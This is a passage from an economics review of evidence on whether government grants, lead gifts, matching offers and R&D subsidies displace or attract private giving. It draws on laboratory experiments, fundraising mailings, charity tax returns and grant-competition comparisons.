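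Wording also changes how much people give. In an earlier experiment with the same $15 and $5, Bolton and Katok had called the task a game between Player A and Player B. In the later one they called it a distribution task and described the money as "provisionally distributed", and students gave much more. Bolton and Katok suggested that selfishness is acceptable in a competition but less so when sharing out money, so a government grant might likewise affect private gifts by changing what people feel they owe.

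### When others already give a lot

All these experiments measured displacement at one level of outside support. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) varied that level, which allowed a sharper test of warm glow against concern for the outcome. As outside support grows, warm glow increasingly motivates a donor's last dollars, as it does when a charity has many donors, so displacement should fall.

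The experimenters needed a charity that nobody else was funding, so they created one for each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a child aged 1 to 12 whose home had suffered a serious fire. The American Red Cross would give the child books, bought with a fixed sum from a foundation plus whatever the student added. The students knew that no other donor was paying for books.

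Each student made six decisions with different starting amounts, and the experimenters carried out one picked at random. In one decision the student had $46 and the foundation gave $4. In another the student had $40 and the foundation gave $10, which is the same as taxing the student $6 and spending it on the child. A second pair of decisions differed by the same $6 shift, but the foundation's gift started at $28. In other pairs, the foundation gave $6 more and the student's starting amount stayed the same.

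The displacement rate for the tax-like change was 0.97 when the foundation gave little and 0.82 when it gave a lot. These figures allow for students who gave nothing or everything and so couldn't adjust in one direction. The evidence for a decline is modest (p = 0.07), but a decline is what impure altruism predicts. At the low level, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues couldn't reject complete crowding out, so if they had tested only that level, they would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

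The other comparisons can be checked against the previous section's rule for a single donor, that an outside dollar displaces 1 − a dollars of the donor's giving, where a is the share of an extra dollar the donor would give. Students with $6 more gave away about 40 cents of each extra dollar, so a purely altruistic student would withdraw about 60 cents for each dollar of outside money. Students withdrew 55 cents when the foundation was giving little, close to the prediction, but only 36 cents when it was giving a lot.

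Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also fitted a utility function of the kind used in the previous section, with separate weights on the child's total and on the student's own gift. The weights were 0.594 on the child's total and 0.021 on the student's own gift, so for the average student, warm glow counted for about a thirtieth as much as the outcome. When they fitted the function to each student separately, 37 students looked like pure altruists, 33 had both motives and 8 gave only for warm glow.

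Warm glow accounts for 4% to 6.5% of giving when the calculation uses a single average student, and 22% to 33% when it uses each student's own weights. The second estimate is higher because a few students with strong warm glow gave generously. Students who gave only for warm glow gave $21.54 on average, slightly more than the $20.43 that pure altruists gave. Altruism explains most of the giving in both calculations.

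Two other laboratory results bear on the mix of motives. *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving* reports that the choices of 66% of donors fitted a model with both motives, while only 40% made choices consistent with pure altruism. IZA World of Labor describes a test in which subjects could give part of $10 to a charity, and an anonymous proctor reduced their own gift to the same charity by whatever amount the subject gave. The charity received the same total whatever the subject did, so a pure altruist had no reason to give. Subjects still gave about 20% of their money.

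The table shows the laboratory results on the common scale. For the children's books experiment, it uses the rates not adjusted for students who gave nothing or everything.

| Experiment | Recipient | Source of the extra money | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | group fund | compulsory investment by the players | 0.72 (0.84 in final rounds) |
| Sutter and Weck-Hannemann | group fund | compulsory investment by the players | almost 1 |
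| Chan and colleagues | group fund | compulsory investment by the players | 0.67 or 0.96, depending on its size |
| Bolton and Katok | another student | donor starts with less | 0.74 |
| Eckel and colleagues, no mention of tax | chosen charity | donor starts with less | close to 0 |
| Eckel and colleagues, tax mentioned | chosen charity | donor starts with less | close to 1 |
| Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, others give $4 | books for a child | donor starts with less | 0.94 |
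| Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, others give $28 | books for a child | donor starts with less | 0.77 |
| Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, others give $4 | books for a child | outside money | 0.55 |
| Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, others give $28 | books for a child | outside money | 0.36 |

The experimental average of 0.64 therefore combines results from near 0 to near 1, and much of the spread comes from how the experiments are designed. A rate of 1 is expected when people see that they have paid for the grant and the recipient has little other funding. Grants funded from outside displace less giving, as do grants to a recipient that already has plenty.

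### Lead gifts and matching offers in real appeals

In the laboratory, outside support is part of the task, whereas in a real appeal the fundraiser can choose when to announce a large gift and what conditions to attach. The lead-gift models imply that the announcement may attract other donors, either by assuring them that the project will go ahead or by showing that a well-informed donor thinks highly of the charity.

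John List and David Lucking-Reiley tested the first idea in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002). They wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university's capital campaign and varied the share of the goal that the university had already secured. Raising that share from 10% to 67% increased total giving nearly sixfold, because more households gave and their gifts were larger. Pure altruists who expected the project to go ahead anyway would have given less, since the campaign needed less from them. Some letters promised to return the money if the campaign missed its goal, which raised giving by about 20%.

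In his NBER paper, Andreoni cites this experiment as confirming his fixed-cost model. The conditions favoured crowding in, because the campaign had a definite goal and half a project may be worth little. The experiment also had no comparison group without seed money, so it measures the effect of a larger lead gift, not the effect of having one at all.

Many large donors attach a match to their gift. A match can be made financially equivalent to a tax rebate. A donor who gives $20 and gets half of it back has spent $10, and the charity has $20. The result is the same if the donor gives $10 and somebody matches it dollar for dollar. Yet Eckel and Grossman (2002) found in a laboratory experiment that the charity received significantly more under the match. One simple explanation is that many people decide on a round sum and give it whatever the offer. A $20 gift leaves the charity with $20 under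 the rebate and $40 under the match.

Dean Karlan and List measured how much a match adds to what people would have given anyway, which the comparison with a rebate doesn't show. Their study, *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), used letters to about 50,000 earlier donors to a politically liberal non-profit in the United States. Some letters made no mention of a match, and the others offered one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. Offering a match raised the money given per letter by 19%, not counting the match itself, and the chance of a gift by 22%. The more generous ratios worked no better than one to one.

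This result implies only mild crowding in. If a set of letters would bring in $100 without a match and $119 with one, a one-to-one match costs the matching donor $119 and attracts $19 of other money, a displacement rate of −0.16. A three-to-one match costs $357 and attracts the same $19, a rate of −0.05. The matching donor's money is new to the charity only if that donor would have withheld it had the others given nothing. A donor who would have paid anyway adds only $19 to the charity's income by offering the match.

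The 19% also combines two effects, because a match offer both lowers the price of giving and reveals that a large donor supports the charity. The lower price seems to have had little effect on its own. Raising the match from one-to-one to three-to-one halves the cost of getting a dollar to the charity, from 50 cents to 25 cents, and donors didn't respond.

Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul separated the two effects in *Matched Fundraising* (2011), an experiment with letters from the Bavarian State Opera. Some letters only announced that a lead donor had made a large gift to the project. Others offered to use that donor's money to match what the recipient gave. Recipients gave the most when the letter only announced the gift. Matching raised the total including the lead donor's money, but it partly displaced the recipients' own giving.

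A recipient who cares about how much reaches the project might well respond this way. Someone who wants the project to get €100 must give €100 after a plain announcement, but only €50 with a one-to-one match. Warm glow may also make a match less appealing. IZA World of Labor reports a theoretical argument that donors get less of the pleasure of giving from matched dollars than from their own, while the extra money makes their gifts less necessary. If a lead donor is committed to paying anyway, these results favour an unconditional announcement over a match, at least when the other donors are members of the public. Conditional pledges between large funders, such as Tallinn's, differ because the funders can negotiate.

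The identity of the lead donor matters too, which supports the idea that donors learn about a charity from others' gifts. Karlan and List's *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* (2020) covers two mailings for a charity that works on poverty. In the first, earlier donors gave more when the letter announced a match from the Gates Foundation than when it mentioned no match. This comparison again can't separate the effect of the match from the effect of knowing who funded it. The second mailing went to people who had never given to the charity. Every letter offered a match, but only some named the Gates Foundation as its source. Naming the foundation raised more money, and the difference lasted after the matching period ended. Since the price of giving was the same in both kinds of letter, the name must have caused the difference. Naming a little-known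 donor would probably not have the same effect.

### What the experiments leave out

The stakes in all these experiments were small. Laboratory subjects typically had between $10 and $46 to divide, and the money came from the experimenter. The letters went to people making ordinary household gifts. A foundation that gives a research laboratory $5 million usually investigates it first, so it has less need of a lead gift as a sign of quality. The crowding-in that Karlan and List observed may therefore be weaker among funders who do their own research.

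Most laboratory subjects were also anonymous and made a single choice, or several choices without seeing the results. They couldn't build a reputation, punish someone who didn't pay a share or ask others what they planned to do. The token game came closest to a lasting relationship because the same partners played four rounds together. Its displacement rate was 0.715 overall and 0.84 in the final rounds, when the relationship was about to end. Funders who meet every year may behave more like players in the earlier rounds, but nobody has tested this with grantmakers.

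Laboratory experiments also leave out fundraising. Every subject in them has to make a decision, whereas outside the laboratory somebody usually has to ask people to give. Andreoni's NBER paper describes an experiment with Justin Rao and Hanna Trachtman in which Salvation Army bell ringers stood at one or both entrances of a grocery store. When the ringers asked shoppers to give and covered only one door, traffic through the other door rose by 30%. When they covered both doors, asking aloud nearly doubled the money collected compared with only ringing the bell. A charity that stops asking after it wins a grant could therefore lose a large amount in gifts, and a dictator game would not measure that loss.

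A professional grantmaker that gives less to one grantee would usually have to choose another for the money it saves, and none of these experiments offered that choice. When laboratory subjects give less, they keep the difference, so the measured crowding-out rate is a loss to all charitable giving. In the mailings, the money that a lead gift attracts may come from the donor's own spending or from other charities, and one charity's records can't show which.

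## Charities' accounts and tax returns before and after government grants

Charities in the United States and Canada file yearly tax returns that list their private gifts, government grants and fundraising spending. Researchers can use these returns to follow the same charities for a decade or more and see how gifts changed when grants rose. Unlike participants in an experiment, donors may not know about the grant, and the charity's managers can respond to it, for instance by holding fewer galas.

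Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, describe most earlier estimates of crowding out from this kind of evidence as quite small, often near zero and sometimes suggesting that grants increase donations. They suspected that events such as hurricanes, which increase both grants and donations, had hidden the displacement.

### From no displacement to half

Payne had tested this suspicion in 1998 with the tax returns of 430 American shelters, human-services charities and similar organisations from 1982 to 1992. A plain regression gave a displacement rate of about 0. She then used total government payments to individuals in each state, through programmes such as welfare, as an instrument for grants. A state with generous payments probably also gives generous grants to charities, for reasons unrelated to any one shelter's popularity. With this instrument the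 estimate rose to about 0.5, and she could rule out both 0 and 1.

Larger welfare payments also reduce the need for shelters, so donors may give less even to a shelter whose grant hasn't changed. Estimates using this instrument would wrongly attribute that fall to the grant, making the 0.5 estimate too high.

### Whether charities stop asking

Payne's estimate covers the whole fall in gifts, whether donors lost interest or the charity cut back its fundraising. In 2003, Andreoni and Payne studied the charity's side using the tax returns of 534 social service organisations and 233 arts organisations between 1982 and 1998. Popular charities tend both to win grants and to campaign hard, so they too needed an instrumental variable. They estimated that a $1,000 grant led an arts organisation to spend $265 less on fundraising and a social service organisation $54 less. Grants reduced fundraising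 by about 52% in the arts and 32% in social services.

These are large cuts, but the gifts lost depend on how much the cancelled fundraising would have brought in. If a dollar spent on appeals raises only a dollar, a charity that stops making appeals loses no net income.

### Splitting the loss between donors and fundraisers

For their 2011 study, Andreoni and Payne started with 41,442 American organisations that had at least three years of tax returns between 1985 and 2002. They dropped any charity that had never reported a private gift, a government grant or fundraising costs, and kept 8,062, more than half of them in human services. On average, these charities received $787,000 a year in gifts and $905,000 in grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

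They then used instruments to make three separate estimates. They estimated the effect of grants on gifts using the seniority of each state's members of Congress, the same kind of instrument as in their Canadian study. The displacement rate was 0.76, compared with −0.03 in a plain regression. They estimated the effect of fundraising on gifts using changes in the charity's debts and in its costs for office space and heating, because managers whose bills rise have to raise more money. Each dollar of fundraising brought in $5.64. They estimated the effect of grants on fundraising using congressional seniority again, and found that charities cut fundraising by 14 cents for each dollar of grants.

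By these estimates, a $1,000 grant reduces fundraising by about $140. At $5.64 in gifts for each dollar of fundraising, the charity loses about $800 in gifts. But gifts fall by only about $760, so donors must have given about $40 more for some other reason, perhaps because the grant improved their opinion of the charity. Reduced fundraising therefore accounts for about 105% of the loss, and the donors' own reaction is a very slight crowding in. The charity also keeps the $140 it didn't spend on fundraising, so it has about $380 more for its services. Measured by money for services instead of gifts, the displacement rate is 0.62.

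Andreoni and Payne estimate that a charity that kept its fundraising unchanged after a government grant would also keep its donations. If this is right, a government could prevent most crowding out by requiring the charity to keep up its appeals or to match part of the grant with new donations.

The return of $5.64 per dollar spent on fundraising is consistent with charities that stop asking for donations once they reach a target, and it is normal for fundraising. According to a manual that Andreoni and Payne cite, established charities should expect to raise $3 to $10 per dollar, and Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, reported a median of $10.

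### How firm the split is

The displacement rate of 0.76 has a standard error of 0.295, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.18 and 1.34. The working-paper version, Andreoni and Payne (2010), put the rate at 0.72, a negligible difference given that range. The instruments are also fairly weak. Their F-statistic, which measures how well they predict grants, is 7.13, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. They also predict grants in an unexpected direction, since charities received smaller grants when their state's Democratic members of Congress had more seniority. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may steer money to individuals or to the government's own services instead. If so, seniority also changes how much people need charities, which could affect gifts directly.

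The results also depend on which charities are in the sample.

| Sample | Displacement rate | Share due to reduced fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 0.76 | 105% |
| Without crime and legal charities | 0.55 | 80% |
| Without food charities | 0.57 | 132% |
| With environmental charities | 1.26 | 72% |
| With youth development charities | 1.24 | 89% |
| With charities that never received a grant | 1.23 | 85% |

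Reduced fundraising explains at least 70% of the loss in every version, but they all assume that each fundraising dollar brings in between $4 and $6, which would be too high if charities under-report what they spend on fundraising. If the true return were $3.38, the figure from the plain regression, reduced fundraising would explain 63% of the loss in the main sample, and donors would have withdrawn about $280 for each $1,000 of grants on their own. If the return were $5.64 but charities cut fundraising by only $54 for each $1,000 of grants, as the social service organisations did in the 2003 study, reduced fundraising would explain about 40%. It probably explains a large part of the loss, but it explains nearly all of it only if the estimates of the return and of the fundraising cut are both about right.

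The sample also excludes charities that never spend money on fundraising, so the result can't be extended to them. An organisation that relies on a few large grants and sends no appeals has little fundraising to cut, so any crowding out would have to come from its funders deciding to give less.

Some of the lost gifts may also have gone to other charities. If an appeal mostly attracts donors who would otherwise have given elsewhere, other charities receive more when a grant recipient stops asking, and the field loses less than the recipient does. Andreoni and Payne acknowledge this and know of no estimate of how much fundraising merely moves donors from one charity to another. On the other hand, fundraisers find that a donor's first gift is the hardest to obtain and that repeat gifts come easily, so a charity that stops recruiting donors for a year may lose gifts for many years afterwards.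 Estimates that match each year's gifts to the same year's grants would miss those later losses.

### Who gives less in Canada

American returns combine gifts from individuals, companies and foundations in one figure, but Canadian returns separate them. Andreoni and Payne used this detail in two versions of a study. The 2011 version, *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, followed 6,554 social welfare and community charities between 1992 and 2006. The 2013 version, which found displacement rates between 0.83 and 0.98, used a larger sample and different political instruments. Both divide private income into tax-receipted gifts, mostly from individuals; income from events such as galas and sponsored runs; and money from other charities, mainly foundations.

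| Source of private income | Lost per grant dollar, 2011 version | Lost per grant dollar, 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts with a tax receipt | $0.09 | $0.19 to $0.36 |
| Fundraising events | $0.54 | $0.27 to $0.55 |
| Other charities and foundations | $0.36 | $0.15 to $0.30 |
| All private income | $1.07 | $0.83 to $0.98 |

The 9 cents in the 2011 version is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so individuals appeared hardly to cut their direct gifts. In the 2013 version, they cut them by a fifth to a third of the grant. Andreoni and Payne attribute all of this fall to charities asking less, and estimate that individuals would otherwise have given 24 to 41 cents more for each dollar of grants. In most of the estimates, income from events fell the most. Galas and sponsored runs take a lot of staff time, so managers may be glad to drop them once they have a grant.

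The loss of donations from other charities matters most for research funding, where foundations are important donors. Andreoni and Payne expected foundations to react more strongly than individuals, because foundations know more about a charity and so learn less from a government award. The 2011 version supports this. Foundations and other charities supplied only an eighth of the average charity's private income but accounted for a third of the loss, and about 28 of the 36 cents came from their own decisions rather than from reduced fundraising.

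In both versions, foundation money falls when a charity wins a government grant, but the 2013 version gives weaker evidence that foundations withdraw it on their own initiative. Foundations and other charities supplied 27% of private income in the larger sample and accounted for between 17% and 33% of the loss, so their giving fell roughly in proportion to other private income. Andreoni and Payne's estimate of the part due to the foundations' own decisions ranges from 14 cents on the dollar down to 1 cent.

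For Canada, the split of displacement between donors giving less and charities fundraising less is also less certain than the total. Andreoni and Payne tried four sets of political instruments, and the estimated effect on fundraising varied much more than the displacement rate. The last column below multiplies each fall in fundraising by $5.11, their estimate of the gifts that a dollar of fundraising brings in.

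| Seniority of federal members used as the instrument | Displacement rate | Fall in fundraising per grant dollar | Implied share due to fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals; Conservatives | 0.86 | 2 cents | 12% |
| Liberals; Conservatives; members of the province's ruling party | 0.84 | 10 cents | 61% |
| Liberals; members of the province's ruling party | 0.83 | 22 cents | 135% |
| Liberals, alone and adjusted for the party's share of provincial seats | 0.98 | 20 cents | 104% |

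Andreoni and Payne used the 22-cent estimate because it was the most statistically significant, though it falls just short of the usual 5% level. They say the effect of grants on fundraising is the hardest of their quantities to measure. With the 2-cent estimate, nearly all the displacement in Canada would come from donors and foundations deciding to give less, and the extra giving by individuals would disappear. The Canadian data are therefore good evidence that a grant reduces these charities' other income by most of the grant's value, but much weaker evidence about why.

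The charities were also small, receiving about $49,000 a year in private money on average. Andreoni and Payne removed the largest tenth by revenue because some of those figures looked like scanning errors. In the 2011 version they removed the largest 15% and found a displacement rate of 1.07. Removing only the largest 5% lowered the rate to 0.60. Including Quebec, where private giving is noticeably different, lowered it from 1.07 to 0.74.

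In *Crowding Out of Private Contributions by Government Funding*, Devlin and Planatscher (2025) compared Canadian charities that serve Indigenous people, 57% of which receive government funding, with all other charities, 35% of which do. Government funding displaced private gifts to Indigenous-serving charities in every version of their analysis. The effect was at least as large as at other charities, and usually larger, and it was the same on and off reserves. An average displacement rate for all social charities may therefore be too low for those that depend most on public money.

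### Grants that brought in gifts

Heutel found strong evidence of the opposite in a large panel of American non-profits' tax returns: government grants crowd in private donations. The effect was larger for younger charities, which is what we would expect if donors take a grant as a sign of quality.

Growth could produce the same pattern. A new charity with an energetic founder may double its grants and its gifts within two years without either causing the other, while an old charity's income changes slowly. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need grants that some young charities received by luck.

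Heutel also tested whether private gifts displace government grants. His estimates suggested that they do, but were not statistically significant, so governments may not respond to private gifts at all. There is much less evidence on this effect than on whether government grants displace private gifts, though it is the one that matters to a philanthropist wondering whether a public agency will cut its support in response to a gift.

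Heutel used American tax returns, as did Andreoni and Payne, so their disagreement probably comes largely from which charities they chose and how they handled factors that affect both grants and donations. Andreoni and Payne's estimated crowding-out rate ranges from 0.55 to 1.26 depending on the mix of charities. Both effects could also be real, with grants attracting donations to young charities and displacing them at established ones that have a lot of fundraising to cut.

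### The whole literature pooled

Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers collected such results in *Government support and charitable donations*. About two thirds of the estimates were negative, with lower gifts where government support was higher, and about one third were positive. The result depended strongly on the method. On average, an extra dollar of government support reduced gifts by $0.64 in experiments and was associated with a $0.06 increase in other data.

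They also found that studies of direct government spending were more likely to report crowding out than studies of subsidies to organisations. Many researchers had argued the reverse, since donors ought to react most to money that goes to the charity they support. One possible reason is that a subsidy signals the government's approval of the charity, while direct spending reduces the need for charity. For example, when a government serves free school lunches, some families have less reason to visit a food bank, and the food bank's donors have less reason to give. *In-kind Government Assistance and Crowd-out of Charitable Services* (Ruffini, Öztürk and Pekgün, 2023) studies such a programme.

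Results also differed by level of government. Central government support was associated with higher donations, while measures combining several levels tended to be associated with lower ones. Andreoni and Payne's data are in the second group because the tax returns combine federal, state or provincial, and local grants.

The average of −0.06 is a poor guess for any particular grant. It combines studies that accounted for common causes with studies that ignored them, and the estimates are so far apart that their average can be near zero even if few of them are. De Wit and colleagues later compared four theoretical perspectives on displacement and concluded that none of them sufficiently explains such scattered evidence.

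### Why experiments and charity records disagree

Experimenters find a displacement rate about 0.7 higher than researchers who use other data. If the gap exists because some factors affect both grants and donations, it should shrink when researchers remove their influence, and it does in the studies by Payne and Andreoni.

| Study | Plain regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, United States, 1998 | about 0 | about 0.5 |
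| Andreoni and Payne, United States, 2011 | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Andreoni and Payne, Canada, 2011 version | −0.01 | 0.95 to 1.07 |
| Andreoni and Payne, Canada, 2013 version | 0.01 | 0.83 to 0.98 |

In each study, using instruments raised the estimated rate by at least 0.5, which would close most or all of the gap. But Payne worked on all four studies, which rely on political or welfare-spending instruments that may affect donors in other ways. Studies using other methods have often found no displacement. IZA World of Labor describes a study of nineteenth-century Britain that used a county's distance from London as its instrument, because counties nearer the capital paid more poor relief to keep labourers from leaving. It still found that spending on the poor and charities' income rose together. The comparison of winners and losers of UK lottery grants also found no displacement. Common causes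 clearly bias the plain regressions, but the estimated size of that bias depends on whether the political instruments are valid.

Another explanation is that donors outside the laboratory don't know about the grants. An American charity's tax return, which lists its grants, may become public only after its donors have given. The Dutch study *Heterogeneity in crowding-out* (2017) matched a survey of donors with newspaper coverage and charities' finances from 2002 to 2014, and found that the coverage often did not reflect real changes in government support. Donations still fell as government support rose in social services, health and nature conservation, though not in international development. In the United States, some states spend lottery profits on education. IZA World of Labor reports that this reduced private gifts to education by 8%, and that heavier advertising of the lottery's purpose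 in some states partly explains the fall. Donors there seem to have given less when they heard about the money. Foundations in the 2011 Canadian study had better information than ordinary donors and also withdrew more.

The Dutch donors gave more to fields that lost government funding, but not enough to make up for the cut.

Fundraising alone can't explain why displacement is larger in experiments than in studies of charities. Experiments leave out the gifts that a charity loses when it stops asking, so they should show less displacement. The agreement between 0.76 in the American tax returns and 0.64 in the experiments is also partly a coincidence, because the whole loss in the experiments comes from donors who choose to give less, while almost none of it does in Andreoni and Payne's main estimate.

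The two accounts imply different results for a grant that requires a charity to keep its fundraising at the previous year's level. If Andreoni and Payne's split is right, gifts to the charity would hardly change. If donors know about the grant and behave as they do in the laboratory, gifts would fall by more than half the grant's value, regardless of the charity's fundraising.

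## Grant competitions: winners compared with near-winners

The tax-return studies disagree partly because a politician's seniority may affect gifts in ways other than through grants. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff in grant competitions gives more credible evidence, because the two groups differ mainly in luck.

### How scores separate the grant from the applicant

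The Czech ALFA programme paid out about €340 million in research subsidies between 2011 and 2018, mainly to companies. Three or four evaluators scored each proposal out of 100. The Technology Agency of the Czech Republic ranked the proposals by average score and funded as many as its budget allowed. The lowest winning score was 71 in the first round, 77 in the second, 83 in the third and 85 in the fourth, so a proposal with 84 points would have won in the third round but lost in the fourth.

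Bajgar and Srholec (2023), in *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?*, kept only proposals within five points of the cutoff and gave the closest ones the most weight. They fitted one line relating score to later research spending among the losers, and another among the winners. If better companies would spend more anyway, spending should rise smoothly with the score, so a sudden jump at the cutoff is the effect of the subsidy.

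The method fails if somebody lifts favoured applicants over the cutoff, which would leave unusually few proposals just below it and unusually many just above. Bajgar and Srholec found this pattern in the second round and dropped that round, which left 176 winning and 260 losing proposals within five points of the cutoff. They also used 38 comparisons to check whether winners and losers had differed before the programme. Four showed a difference at the 10% significance level, about as many as chance would produce.

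The best proposals probably appeal to other funders too, so a grant to one of them may displace more money than a grant to a borderline one.

Such a comparison can overstate displacement in the field, as the earlier example of laboratories A and B showed, but it can also show crowding in that hasn't happened. Suppose two laboratories with almost equal scores compete for a $1 million grant, and a foundation then gives $1 million to whichever wins. Comparing them gives a displacement rate of −1, but the foundation would have given the money to one of them anyway, so the true rate for the field is 0. Similarly, if a winning company takes customers or scientists from a losing one, the loser's decline makes the grant look more effective than it was.

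### The UK lottery's large grants

*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) studies applications to the UK National Lottery's Grants for Large Projects. It uses a difference-in-differences comparison, following the incomes of successful and refused applicants from 2002 to 2008. A regression discontinuity was impossible because the awards had no fixed cutoff. Assessors scored each application on seven criteria, such as whether the project met a clear need, but committee members could depart from the scores and sometimes did. Of the 5,071 applications, 61% succeeded, and the average grant was about £151,000.

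After the decision, the winners' total income rose by just over 20% compared with that of the refused charities. Total income includes the grant, so complete crowding out would have meant no such rise, and Andreoni and colleagues could reject complete crowding out.

Winners' and losers' incomes had followed the same trend before the competition, but a committee might still have favoured charities that were about to grow. To check for this, Andreoni and colleagues repeated the comparison with two groups of borderline applicants. The first group scored above the weakest winner and below the strongest loser at the same meeting, so the committee could plausibly have funded or rejected any of them. Committees followed the scores so loosely that this group made up about 60% of all applications. The second group consisted of winners with below-average scores and losers with above-average ones. Most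 of these losers had applied to meetings with more competition, and might have won at another meeting. Winning raised income by a similar amount in both groups.

The effect depended on the charity's size. Winning raised total income by about 50% at charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, and by about 20% at those with £100,000 to £1 million. Andreoni and colleagues found no detectable effect above £1 million, but this is not evidence that large charities lose other money when they win a grant. Among charities with incomes above £5 million, the median income was £26.6 million and the median grant was £140,000, paid over up to three years. Such a grant is worth about 0.2% of a year's income, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of several per cent, even if no other funder reacted.

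For the two smaller groups, Andreoni and colleagues also estimated how much total income rose per pound of grant, which gives these displacement rates.

| Charity's yearly income | Comparison | Rate after three years | Rate after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 to £100,000 | all applicants | 0.12 | 0 |
| £10,000 to £100,000 | borderline, same meeting | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| £10,000 to £100,000 | borderline, different meetings | 0.20 | −0.03 |
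| £100,000 to £1 million | all applicants | 0.07 | −0.64 |
| £100,000 to £1 million | borderline, same meeting | 0.52 | −0.11 |
| £100,000 to £1 million | borderline, different meetings | 0.22 | −0.50 |

According to Andreoni's NBER summary, the evidence of crowding in is strongest for charities with incomes under £1 million. In the table, all of that crowding in is among charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million, and it is uncertain. Their five-year crowding-out rate of −0.64 is statistically different from 0 only at the 10% level, and the borderline comparisons don't confirm it. Among charities with incomes below £100,000, the grant neither displaced other money nor attracted any, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a five-year rate much above 0.3.

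Much of it also comes from the fourth year after the decision, when these charities' incomes were 52p higher for each pound of grant. Without that year the rate would be −0.13. The income records end in 2008, so the fourth-year figure includes only charities whose applications were decided by 2004.

If the late rise is real, it fits Andreoni's fixed-cost model, because charities of this size were the most likely to ask for money for services, many of them new. Once a grant has paid for setting up a service, the charity may find it easier to raise money to keep it running. The charities' spending rose about as much as their income, so they spent the money instead of saving it.

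When Andreoni and colleagues adjusted for differences between applicants, charities that won a grant were about 27% less likely to stop filing accounts. Without those adjustments, the difference was not significant. Some of the refused charities that stopped filing may have closed. The income comparisons leave out charities that no longer report, so they probably understate a grant's effect on a fragile organisation.

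These results are far from the displacement rates of 0.76 in American tax returns and 0.83 to 0.98 in Canadian ones. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the lottery mostly paid for separate, new activities for which a charity might never have sought other money. They had data only on total income, so they couldn't tell whether donors, foundations or public agencies had reacted.

### Subsidies for company research in the Czech Republic

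Bajgar and Srholec matched scores from the ALFA competition to the official survey of companies' research spending, the outcome that matters most for displacement. According to their 2023 study, earlier comparisons of this kind lacked such data and used investment, patents or later financing instead.

Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, estimated that each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.3 units of additional research spending at companies with up to 250 employees. Their measure of spending includes both publicly and privately funded research, so the 2.3 units probably include the subsidy itself. If so, companies added about 1.3 units of other money, a displacement rate of −1.3. If the 2.3 units excluded the subsidy, the rate would be −2.3.

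The programme's rules could account for the whole effect, even if the subsidy attracted no money beyond the companies' compulsory share. ALFA capped its subsidy at 45% to 80% of project costs for small companies and 35% to 75% for medium-sized ones, depending on the round, the type of research and whether a research organisation took part. The company had to pay the rest. If a project would not have happened without the subsidy, and the subsidy covered 43% of its cost, each unit of subsidy would bring 2.3 units of research spending. The estimate therefore suggests that most of the subsidised projects at these companies were new.

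The extra spending continued after the projects ended, and Bajgar and Srholec think the same agency's later subsidies may explain this. To the extent that they do, the original funder paid for the continued spending, so it is not crowding in.

Large companies reacted differently. The 2023 version of the study found that, while the subsidised projects lasted, large companies' publicly funded research rose by about 70% and their privately funded research fell by about 28%. Their total spending did not change significantly. This suggests a displacement rate of around 1, though the estimate is imprecise. The companies also spent more on research equipment and buildings and less on running costs such as staff. These shifts mostly disappeared once the subsidy ended.

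The percentages are hard to take literally. Subsidies came to roughly 1 million crowns (about €40,000) a year per company, while the median subsidised large company spent 26.7 million crowns on research, so a 28% fall in its private spending would be several times the subsidy. The estimated 62% gain at small and medium-sized companies during the projects is also several times too large for a subsidy of this size, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 16% and 125%. The published ratio of 2.3 is much more believable. For large companies, Bajgar and Srholec warn that a subsidy is often little more than an accounting operation and that their estimates should be read with caution.

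The extra research spending did not bring clear economic gains. Sales at the smaller companies rose in the short term, but Bajgar and Srholec found no effect on their patents, employment, or longer-term sales and productivity. One possible reason is that companies would have carried out their more profitable projects without a grant. The additional projects may still have benefited other companies, which this comparison can't detect.

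### Other competitions for company grants

*Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014), an earlier study from northern Italy, found the same divide by size. It compared companies on either side of the score needed for a regional research subsidy. Among all companies together, the subsidy had no significant effect on investment. Small companies raised their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, a displacement rate of 0, while larger ones didn't raise it at all, a rate of 1. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews a later study of the programme, which found that the subsidies increased patenting most at smaller companies and that only small companies began to patent for the first time.

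Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) examined whether US government grants attract outside investors. Howell used applicant rankings to compare winners with near-winners in the Department of Energy's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies fund research at small companies. An early-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The larger grants of around $1 million that some winners received next had no such effect.

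Converting a probability into a displacement rate requires knowing how much the investors put in. If each investment were a hypothetical $5 million, nine more funded companies per hundred grants would mean an average of $450,000 in extra investment per grant, a displacement rate of −3 for the company. The rate for the whole field would be closer to 0, since a venture fund that backs a grant winner has less left for other companies.

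The European Union's SME Instrument, which awarded small and medium-sized companies up to €2.5 million, made it possible to test why investors respond to grants. Outside experts ranked the applicants and the budget determined the cutoff, as in the Czech programme. Some companies received only a "quality stamp", a mark of approval without money. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, found that companies improved their performance if they received the money but not if they received only the stamp. Fornaro notes that the funded companies also attracted more private funding.

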